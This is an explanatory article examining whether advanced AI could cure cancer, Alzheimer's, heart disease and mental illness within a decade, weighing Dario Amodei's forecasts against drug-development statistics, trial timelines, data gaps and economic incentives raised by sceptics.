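# Would a superintelligence deliver medical cures? The arguments, the evidence and how to judge the forecasts

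## What is being predicted, and how a treatment reaches patients

Leaders of several AI companies predict that advanced artificial intelligence will cure most major diseases, perhaps within ten years. Many physicians and drug developers think that timeline is far too short. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in that time is impossible. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and a biotech executive also objected.

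It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what each side means by AI and by a cure. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Amodei's forecast relies on a weaker form that he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He thinks that many human-level systems may do better than a single superintelligence, according to Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, a summary of one of his interviews. But the AI news site Transformer reported in August 2026 that the companies racing to build self-improving models assume that a problem as hard as cancer needs superintelligence.

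The predicted date depends on how advanced the AI must be. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that AI could compress "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". Shimabukuro (2026) reads this as a forecast about what follows the arrival of powerful AI. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, that window ends between 2033 and 2038. If only superintelligence is enough, the window moves later by however long superintelligence takes to follow powerful AI. In the investor video, though, Amodei counted from the present, which puts his deadline in late 2036. Both statements can hold only if powerful AI arrives by about 2031, and if it arrives that late, the progress must take about five years, the shortest time the essay gives.

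### Several claims under one phrase

"AI will cure disease" can mean things of very different size. The podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, from the Center for Humane Technology, plays three clips in a row. Amodei says that AI "will help us cure cancer". Sam Altman of OpenAI wants tools that can help people make discoveries and address challenges such as curing cancer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks that one day "maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". It helps to pull the claims apart:

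1. AI helps researchers find a drug. This has already happened. Machine learning is nearly everywhere in large-scale biomedical research, and according to Transformer it played a part in the development of Moderna's cancer vaccine.
2. A regulator approves a drug that AI discovered. In August 2026 no drug with that label had reached the market, Transformer reported.
3. One disease becomes curable.
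4. Most diseases become curable. Amodei predicted in September 2026 that AI could help bring this about in five to ten years, as Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026).
5. Fewer people die.

Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the next. A company can find a promising molecule in a week, only for it to fail in patients five years later. A drug can be approved without curing anyone, because regulators also approve drugs that ease symptoms or extend life by a few months. Deaths, the last item on the list, fit less well than the others, since they can fall without any cure, as when people give up smoking, and can hardly change after a cure that few patients can get.

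Speakers easily switch between these claims. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors than Amodei was in the video. They wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" a list of diseases. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer, and then that it will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. His two answers are consistent, but only because being part of how people cure disease is a modest claim.

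### What would count as a cure

Strictly, a cure is a treatment that eliminates a disease so that it does not return after treatment ends. A two- or three-month course of tablets cures hepatitis C in nearly everyone who takes it. Tablets for HIV control the virus well enough that many patients live about as long as other people, but it comes back when they stop taking them. Vaccination against human papillomavirus is a form of prevention, because it stops most cervical cancers from ever starting.

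Any of the three could make a disease something like a "relic of the past", so Amodei's phrase is looser than "cure", the word used in headlines about it. EconoTimes pointed out in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) that his 2024 essay described different goals for each of the four diseases.

Cancer adds a further problem, because the word covers more than 200 diseases. They affect different combinations of cell types and body parts, and a treatment that kills one tumour may do nothing to another. Unlike cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia, most cancers can't be traced to a single molecular fault, and neither can heart disease or Alzheimer's. Even a cancer that sounds local involves much of the body. Transformer describes how a breast tumour releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for its arrival before any of its cells have spread. A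 drug that cured one leukaemia would be a triumph, but some 200 other cancers would still need cures. So "curing cancer in ten years" might mean curing one cancer, the few most common or all of them, and a doctor who calls it impossible may well mean all of them.

A cure also takes time to confirm. Cancer researchers often look at whether patients stay in complete remission for at least five years. By that standard, patients would have to receive a cancer cure by late 2031 for it to be established by late 2036.

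### From a target to a pharmacy

Suppose a company wants a new drug for osteoporosis, a progressive bone disease that mostly affects women after the menopause and leads to fractures. The company starts with a target, which is nearly always a protein. According to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a good target must play a causal role in the disease, and a drug must be able to act on it. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on this protein and on little else, that the body absorbs and keeps for long enough, and that is not too toxic.

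Tests in cells and animals come next. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo describes a reliable animal model for osteoporosis. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after the menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats reliably predicts its effect in people. Most diseases lack an animal model this reliable. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, covered 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that only 20% had led to human trials. The reviewers could determine the outcomes of 83 drugs. Three were new drugs that had won approval for the use tested in the animals, and four more had done so with caveats.

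If the animal results look good enough, the company starts testing the drug in people. In Phase I, researchers give rising doses to a small group, traditionally healthy volunteers, and watch for harm. In Phase II, they give the drug to patients and look for first signs of benefit and for the right dose. In Phase III, they test it in large groups to establish whether it works. Phase III trials for osteoporosis typically involve 10,000 to 16,000 people and last three to five years. Teslo distinguishes the learning in early trials, about how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, from the confirmation that is the main purpose of Phase III. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, whose staff judge whether the drug is safe and effective.

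The osteoporosis trials are so big because their endpoint, the outcome a trial measures, is fractures. Even women at high risk break bones only occasionally, so researchers have to wait until there are enough fractures in both groups for a difference to show. Fractures are a clinical endpoint, meaning one that directly captures how patients feel, function or survive. The alternative is a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that regulators accept because it reliably predicts the clinical one. Bone density is the obvious candidate, since a drug can raise it well before there are enough fractures to compare.

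But a marker can improve without the patient getting measurably better. Biogen designed diranersen, an Alzheimer's drug, to reduce production of tau, a protein linked to the progress of the disease. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* reports that markers of tau fell in the Phase II trial, but the drug missed its primary endpoint, a rating of cognition and daily function. If a regulator had accepted tau as a surrogate, the trial would have counted as positive. Biogen did see signs of slower decline and is going on to later-stage trials, so it is still unclear whether the drug helps patients.

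### How many get through, and how long it takes

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, has the newest industry-wide figures for each stage. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. The last column below applies its success rates to 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I.

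| Stage | Main purpose | Share that passes | Programmes left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | First signs of benefit | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | Benefit in large groups | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | Decision on approval | 91.8% | 67 |

That is about one in 15. People usually quote one in ten, which comes from a 2014 article that arrived at 10.4%. Later updates gave 9.6%, then 7.9%, and now 6.7%. Some of this decline is because companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit, so they drop weak drugs sooner. The Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. But pass rates in Phases II and III also fell, which dropping weak drugs sooner should have prevented. Chancellor suspects that developers picked the easy targets first. The decline may have paused. *IQVIA Institute’s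 Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry held steady in the latest data, and that Phase I results were better for AI-enabled programmes at small companies.

These percentages are less precise than they look. If a company tests a drug in five cancers and gets it approved for one, that counts as four failures and one success, even though patients get a new drug. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) argue that multiplying pass rates from phase to phase introduces bias, and they prefer to divide approvals by the number of drugs that entered Phase I. "About 10%" is a fair round number for general use, but the rate for a particular drug against a particular disease is somewhat lower in recent data.

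The odds also depend heavily on the disease. Blood disorders have the highest rate, at 19.1%. Of the fields that contain Amodei's four diseases, only psychiatry is above average, at 8.8%. The other rates are 6.0% for heart and circulation, 5.3% for neurology, and 4.7% for cancer.

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, so it varies from year to year and is not currently falling. Much of that time is not spent treating patients. Enrolment alone took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA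 Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Including laboratory work, a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from idea to pharmacy, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*.

Amodei made his promise in November 2026. A drug that enters Phase I in early 2027 and moves at the median pace would win approval around the start of 2037, just after his deadline. At today's speed, most of the cures he promises would have to be in human trials already. He expects AI to make the trials much shorter, and his forecast depends on that.

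After approval, doctors still have to prescribe the drug and patients have to get it. Ordinary use can also reveal side effects that the trials missed because they were too small or too tightly controlled. Companies launched 79 new active substances somewhere in the world in 2025. This count includes both cures and drugs that only control a disease or relieve its symptoms.

### Why candidates fail

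The most common reason drugs fail in clinical trials is that they do not help patients enough. *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* attributes 40 to 50% of clinical failures to a lack of efficacy. A drug may act on its target as designed and still fail because the target matters less in humans than it seemed to in the laboratory. Failure rates are highest for drugs that act on a protein no earlier drug has acted on, and for diseases such as Alzheimer's whose causes researchers understand poorly. Some drugs fail narrowly. In a 2026 Phase III trial of seralutinib, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, patients on the drug increased the distance they could walk in six minutes by a median of 28.2 metres, against 13.5 metres on placebo. The difference fell short of the trial's statistical threshold, and the company plans to ask the FDA whether there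 is a way forward.

Other drugs do harm, sometimes at the dose needed for a benefit. Companies also abandon some drugs because they lack market potential. Chancellor writes that this is a leading cause of abandonment, especially in cancer, where many companies pursue the same targets and only a drug that stands out from its rivals is likely to sell. Xtalks cites an analysis in which terminations of industry-sponsored Phase II and III trials roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, with more of the late ones ended for business reasons.

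Counts of stopped trials give a rather different picture from counts of failed drugs. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to sort 28,561 trials that had stopped early by the reason given. Safety accounted for 3.4% of them and negative results, such as doubts about efficacy, for 7.6%. The most common reason, at 36.7%, was that too few patients had enrolled, so thousands of trials ended early whatever the merits of the drug. This does not contradict the figures on efficacy, because the count excludes trials that ran to their planned end and found no benefit.

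## The case for a century of medical progress in a decade

Amodei set out the fullest version of the optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He has worked in biology, collecting data on proteins and building probes to study small groups of neurons, so he accepts that cells grow slowly, trials take years and biological data are noisy. He still thinks AI can speed up medicine about tenfold.

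Amodei borrows his framework from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring another pilot achieves nothing, and economists would say the marginal return to pilots has dropped to zero. He wants people to think the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much progress each extra unit of intelligence adds when other inputs stay fixed. A laboratory short of good ideas would gain a lot from more intelligence, but one waiting for mice to age would gain very little.

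He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have the same problem.
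- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that a far better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, trial rules, habits and governments.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

Amodei thinks most of these limits are firm only in the short run. Over time he expects AI to find ways around them, for example by developing cell tests to replace experiments on live animals, or by helping to create places where trials involve less bureaucracy. He also expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because by then other things will be holding science back. Some people disagree with him on this last point and consider a century of progress in a decade a cautious forecast. They see no reason for AI to stop a little above the best humans, and they doubt that any bottleneck is certain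 to remain once AI applies more intellectual work to it than civilisation has ever spent on a problem.

### How he gets to a tenfold speed-up

The argument has five steps:

1. Powerful AI can do everything a biologist does. It analyses data, but it also chooses experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new methods. Amodei compares it to a senior scientist directing graduate students.
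2. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogramme them to attack a cancer.
3. These discoveries depend mainly on skill. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, they would come at least ten times as often.
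4. Most of them don't depend on one another, so scientists can work on many at once.
5. Trials will not cancel the gain, because a treatment that works very well gets through them quickly.

At one major discovery a year, biologists would make 50 to 100 in the next 50 to 100 years, but at ten a year they would make the same number in only 5 to 10 years.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because too much would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, an average of at least 100 years of progress per year. These views are consistent because latency, the time one treatment takes from idea to use, is different from throughput, the number of treatments completed per year. Running more projects in parallel raises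 throughput but doesn't reduce latency. If every project takes at least three years, a million projects started today will deliver nothing in the first year but a great deal in the fourth.

### What he expects the decade to bring

Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to make his list of medical predictions and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He adds a caveat to most of the items.

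| Area | Forecast | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may hold out; eradication depends on tackling poverty |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most by embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
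| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | None specific; he thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Cures for most, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | Double, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the decade |

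He also expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction.

He names four routes to progress on mental illness: new drugs and genetic research, tools that record and alter the activity of individual neurons, computer models of how the brain goes wrong, and better behavioural therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. He adds that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

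Some of the predictions extend existing trends, which support them less than they seem to. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and Amodei concludes from this that humans would eliminate most cancer this century without AI. But a steady fall of 2% a year cuts the death rate by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and takes nearly 150 years to reach his figure of 95%. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which better laboratory science won't speed up tenfold.

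The forecast of a doubled lifespan, to about 150, has less support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, as Amodei acknowledges. For adults to reach 150, ageing itself would have to slow. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but these results may not carry over to people, and even a 50% increase falls well short of a doubling.

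### Can AI do the whole of a biologist's job?

AI can already do parts of medical research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude, the company's AI model, matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. R&D World reports that Anthropic is confident enough in its models to start its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases that drug companies would not pursue.

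Unlike protein design, much of a biologist's work happens away from a computer. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After six months, his team found that the cause was a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot could have solved this only by noticing an oily film on a dish that should have had none. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology because it demands constant small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence, together with better hardware, could make autonomous laboratories more realistic.

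Until then AI can direct human staff, as Amodei proposes. But the supply of trained staff and laboratory space would still limit progress, and more intelligence wouldn't remove that limit. Good management can't speed up the basic steps much either. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week.

### How much follows from a few discoveries

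McCarty agrees with Amodei that general tools matter a great deal. He thinks making a common method even 10% faster could speed up the whole field, because the United States alone has more than 500,000 life science researchers. Amodei offers his own figures, "one a year" and "more than half", as rough guesses, without a count to support them.

The second number matters because it leaves nearly half of progress to other sources. Suppose major discoveries account for exactly half, and AI makes them ten times as frequent while everything else keeps its present pace. If the two halves add up, progress runs 5.5 times as fast and a decade brings 55 years' worth. But if each new treatment needs a discovery followed by slow development, and the two stages now take equally long, speeding up only the discovery makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, and a decade brings 18 years' worth. Amodei avoids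 this problem by claiming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

Recent history offers little support for the forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade. The price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, and researchers turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012. Yet the share of drugs that get from Phase I to approval has dropped from about 10% to under 7% since 2014. It might have dropped further without the new tools, and tools can take a long time to lead to new medicines. Regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in late 2023, eleven years after the editing tool appeared. If such delays are normal, finding ten such tools a year would not produce many medicines within the decade unless AI also shortened the delays.

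### Was CRISPR overdue?

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that a lack of skill limits major discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, successful projects are often small and unfashionable, and many discoveries came years later than they could have.

Feng Zhang at MIT is an example of repeated success. His team adapted bacterial CRISPR systems into gene editing tools and has since found other programmable proteins, according to MIT News. Luck alone is unlikely to produce such a record. But a first success also brings money, staff and equipment, so it is hard to tell how much skill contributed to the later successes.

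CRISPR is also Amodei's main example of a late discovery. Bacteria use it as an immune system, and he writes that scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. His account makes the delay sound worse than it was. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed a stretch of repeated DNA in a bacterium, but they had no idea what it did. It was 2005 before scientists reported that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and the editing tool followed five years later.

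Even a genius would have found it hard to make this discovery in 1990, because recognizing that the sequences came from viruses required the genomes of those viruses, and biologists had sequenced very few. Much of the delay was therefore spent waiting for data. Some of it was avoidable, since several journals rejected the paper by the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica that first proposed the link to immunity. Amodei mentions similar delays with mRNA vaccines, whose inventor struggled for years to win support. In those cases someone already had the idea, and colleagues and funders held it back. By Amodei's own classification, that is a limit set by people, and it is not obvious that more intelligence would have removed it.

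McCarty gives an example that better supports Amodei's argument. A few years ago Ryan Flynn discovered glycoRNAs, a class of RNA molecules with sugars attached. Nobody had seen them because the standard methods for studying RNA filtered them out. A researcher who had questioned the filtering might have found them much sooner.

All of these discoveries look easier in hindsight than they were. In 1987 CRISPR was one of many unexplained patterns in DNA, and nobody could tell that it would matter. A human laboratory can follow up only a few such patterns, whereas thousands of AI agents might follow up nearly all of them. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a research group that Anthropic formed in spring 2026 to find out whether AI can speed up such discoveries.

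*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the group had about 950 agents search a massive DNA database. One agent spotted an odd pattern of repeats by eye, which led to a previously undescribed enzyme system, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that they do not yet know what the system does or whether it will be useful, and that the announcement has been controversial.

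The find puts Anthropic roughly where biologists stood with CRISPR in 1987. The agents got there within months, which supports Amodei's view that more intelligence can turn up more leads. CRISPR then took another 36 years to become an approved medicine. If Anthropic can quickly work out what its enzymes do and put them to use, that will be much better evidence for a tenfold speed-up than finding them was.

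### Many projects, one supply of patients

Amodei believes that hundreds of major discoveries are waiting for scientists who can better connect known facts, and that "many, perhaps most" of them are independent of one another. CRISPR is again a poor example, because its discoverers needed the results of genome sequencing. Even independent discoveries compete for the same laboratories, animals and patients. Lack of volunteers is already the most common reason trials end early. Testing ten times as many treatments would require about ten times as many patients, unless each trial became much smaller.

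Amodei expects trials to shrink as drugs become more effective. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so a company needs a huge study to show that the benefit is real and worth the harm. He is right that more effective drugs need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the effect size, which is a treatment's benefit relative to the natural variation between patients. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth of the patients. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which won approval in nine months, and thinks a drug that works very well could get through testing in about a year. In June 2026 he urged regulators to prepare for many such drugs.

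This step depends on the earlier ones, because AI first has to produce drugs with large effects. It also helps less with diseases whose outcomes are slow to appear. Even if a cancer drug works very well, doctors need five years to learn whether patients stay in remission that long.

### The forecasts of Hassabis and Altman

Hassabis gives a similar date with more hedging. In April 2025 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. He thought the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. That means around 2035, counting from the interview, whereas Amodei's 2024 forecast counts from the arrival of powerful AI. Hassabis's company has a strong record in the early part of this work, since it built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But design takes up only part of the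 10 to 15 years between idea and pharmacy, and a drug designed instantly would still have to go through trials.

Altman ties his forecast to computing power and has given no date. In September 2025 he wrote that if AI stays on its expected path, it can perhaps "figure out how to cure cancer" with 10 gigawatts of computing, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. AI data centres worldwide already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts, Transformer reports. This doesn't refute Altman, because many companies share that capacity and use most of it for other things. His forecast also covers only working out a cure, which could happen years before doctors had tested it and given it to patients.

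Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has made a much smaller claim with a much earlier deadline. In November 2026 he predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would bring significant progress in health research and in treating disease, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). The deadline is May 2028 at the latest, but significant progress is such a vague standard that he can hardly be proved wrong.

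### How Amodei's forecast lost its condition

Amodei's 2024 forecast depends on when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026 but might be much later. If it came early, he wrote, people might see everything on his list in 7 to 12 years, or between late 2031 and late 2036.

Amodei later repeated the tenfold claim on *60 Minutes*, saying it depended on AI being able to work with leading scientists, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By September 2026 he was counting from the present. The deadline in the November video is the last date in that early range.

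The date has barely moved in two years, but Amodei now presents his aggressive scenario as his forecast. That would make sense if he believes powerful AI has arrived or nearly arrived. In the video he attached a different condition, "if we do this right", and linked it to whether an AI company handles the risks well enough for society to trust it.

His goals have also grown. In 2024 he forecast only better treatment for heart disease. He expected that Alzheimer's could be prevented but doubted that doctors could undo existing damage, so many people who already had it would still have it. Under these forecasts, neither disease would be eliminated within the decade.

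Three months before the video came out, Amodei had been much more modest. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised him for turning the public against AI and called for a more positive message. As Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied on X that the industry faced a crisis of trust which no marketing campaign could fix. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He called talk of AI curing cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said that what would work was actually curing it. In its pitch to investors that month, Anthropic said that its work in health care and biology would improve public feeling about AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*.

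In the passages Constantin quotes from the letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders write that AI could bring cures "within reach", but they set no deadline. Their list of diseases leaves out mental illness and adds rare genetic diseases and the major infectious ones. They also say Anthropic's work can already help drug companies, for example by cutting the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That shortens the wait between a trial and a regulator's decision, but it doesn't shorten the trial itself.

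## The case that intelligence is not what limits cures

Amodei's framework can also support the opposite conclusion. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence wouldn't help medicine if the shortage were of something else. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, thinks medicine is in roughly that position. Her *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) argues that there are already more brilliant scientists than anyone can supply with laboratories and money. Even if superintelligence existed today, she writes, it would run into obstacles that "no amount of compute can overcome". Her institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so she has a stake in this conclusion, as Amodei has in his.

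She started medical school in 2011 and lost her father to cancer of the oesophagus soon afterwards. At the time, about 20% of patients with that cancer survived for five years, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9%.

In an interview with Cameron (2026), *Eric Topol*, the cardiologist Eric Topol said that American science has plenty of talent but that funding is scarce and arrives slowly.

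Some of Javorsky's evidence is weaker. She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals hardly changed. The 73-day figure comes from a projection published in 2011, and taken literally it would mean medical knowledge grows 32-fold every year. Cancer death rates have in fact fallen for decades, and the FDA approved about 46 new drugs a year between 2015 and 2024, up from about 24 a year in the 2000s. But even a doubling is small compared with the growth in research, and the cost of each new drug is better evidence for her point.

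### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold by 2010. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the same period, research tools such as DNA sequencing improved enormously.

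Scannell's group proposed four main causes:

- A new drug has to beat all the old ones. Few insurers will pay much for a slightly better cholesterol pill when good generic ones cost pennies. The group called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would sell badly if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them.
- Regulators became stricter after each safety scandal and rarely relaxed afterwards.
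- Companies tended to respond to problems by adding staff and money.
- Companies put too much faith in basic research and brute force. They screened huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, and success in these tests said less than they had hoped about success in patients.

More intelligence would do little about the first two. It might help with the fourth, but only if AI gets better at choosing targets and molecules. If AI only supplies more candidates, it will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

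The decline in productivity stopped around 2010, and Scannell and other colleagues reported in 2020 that a modest recovery had begun. They linked it partly to better genetic evidence about which proteins cause disease, and partly to a shift towards rare diseases, where new drugs have fewer existing ones to outperform. So knowledge does seem to raise productivity when it answers the right question. The recovery is limited, though, since the share of candidates that get from Phase I to approval has kept falling.

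### What nobody has measured

AI has done best in biology where somebody had already collected the right data. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had deposited about 170,000 protein structures since 1971. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Javorsky said AlphaFold was as much a data story as an AI story. Cancer researchers have no comparable collection. A chess program can generate its own data by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won. Cancer researchers can't do the same, because nobody knows rules that determine whether a patient will recover.

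Some of the missing data are hard to collect. A doctor can take a biopsy to find out why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug, but Transformer points out that the sample contains only some of the tumour's cells at a single moment, and that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells evolve. Researchers can watch cells in a dish for longer, but a dish leaves out most of the body. They also can't experiment freely on people with cancer because, as *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* notes, that would be unethical.

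Existing records are often poor. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says that researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean and sort it, or even whether they can. Errors in diagnosis make the records worse. According to *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024), people with lupus, an immune disease, wait seven years on average for the right diagnosis, and doctors initially tell one in three that the problem is their mental health. A model trained on those records would learn the doctors' mistakes. Javorsky adds that American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing, and that by some estimates up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate.

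Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit concludes that biomedicine will end up limited partly by "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations". This claim is more careful than Javorsky's because it leaves room for intelligence to help. A better scientist will be better at choosing which observations to gather. Flynn's discovery of glycoRNAs, for example, came from looking more closely at material that other researchers were filtering out, and needed no new patients.

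Researchers can also fill some gaps in their data by testing stored samples. UK Biobank, a research project, began recruiting 500,000 volunteers in 2006 and stored their blood. Scientists have since measured nearly 3,000 proteins in samples from about 54,000 of them, and can compare the results with the illnesses these people later developed. Few countries have anything like it. Topol says in EMJ's *Eric Topol* (2026) that the American equivalent, All of Us, started only in 2017 and lacks such long follow-up. However good its AI is, a country that starts collecting today will have to wait until the 2040s for 20 years of follow-up.

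### Diseases that take decades

The second sceptical argument is about time. Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that cancer, heart disease and diseases such as Alzheimer's typically develop for about two decades before symptoms appear. To show that a drug prevents them, researchers must either wait or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease. Kimmel faces the same difficulty in longevity research, where he sees no practical way to measure primate lifespans at scale.

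Javorsky thinks this makes the COVID-19 vaccines, one of Amodei's main examples, a poor guide. People who caught the virus usually fell ill within two weeks, so researchers could soon compare cases in the two groups. Volunteers were also easy to find in a pandemic, and scientists had worked on mRNA technology for more than a decade. She says most trials in cancer or Alzheimer's disease need to follow patients for five or six years.

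AI might shorten the wait by finding a surrogate endpoint, such as a marker in the blood. But to trust the marker, researchers need trials that record both the marker and what eventually happened to the patients. Transformer calls this circular, since those trials have to run at today's speed. It is less circular where researchers kept samples from old trials, because they can test a new marker on patients whose outcomes they already know.

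Javorsky goes too far when she says that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease. Doctors cure most testicular cancers and most childhood leukaemias. Stomach ulcers also looked like a complex chronic disease, with stress and diet among the suspected causes, until two Australian doctors showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. A short course of antibiotics now cures these patients. A disease can look complex because nobody has found its simple cause, and in such cases insight helps a great deal. Some other diseases may also have a simple cause, but it is unlikely that all 200 cancers do.

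### Good drugs that make no money

The third argument is that advances in biology don't fix weak financial incentives to develop drugs. A new antibiotic earns little because doctors try to use it as rarely as possible, to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, and each patient takes it only briefly. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

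Javorsky's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and described in 2020. She says patients still can't get it because antibiotics are unprofitable. That may be part of the reason, but halicin's published successes were in the laboratory and in mice. A drug at that stage in 2020 would be unlikely to reach pharmacies by 2026 even if companies expected it to be very profitable.

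She also cites a Goldman Sachs analyst who asked whether curing patients is "a sustainable business model". A company that cures people loses them as customers, and sales of Gilead's hepatitis C drugs fell steeply after 2015 as fewer patients still needed treatment. But Gilead had already earned tens of billions of dollars from the drugs. A cure for a common, serious disease is a very good product in countries that can pay. The incentive problem is worst for antibiotics, drugs whose patents have expired, and diseases of the poor.

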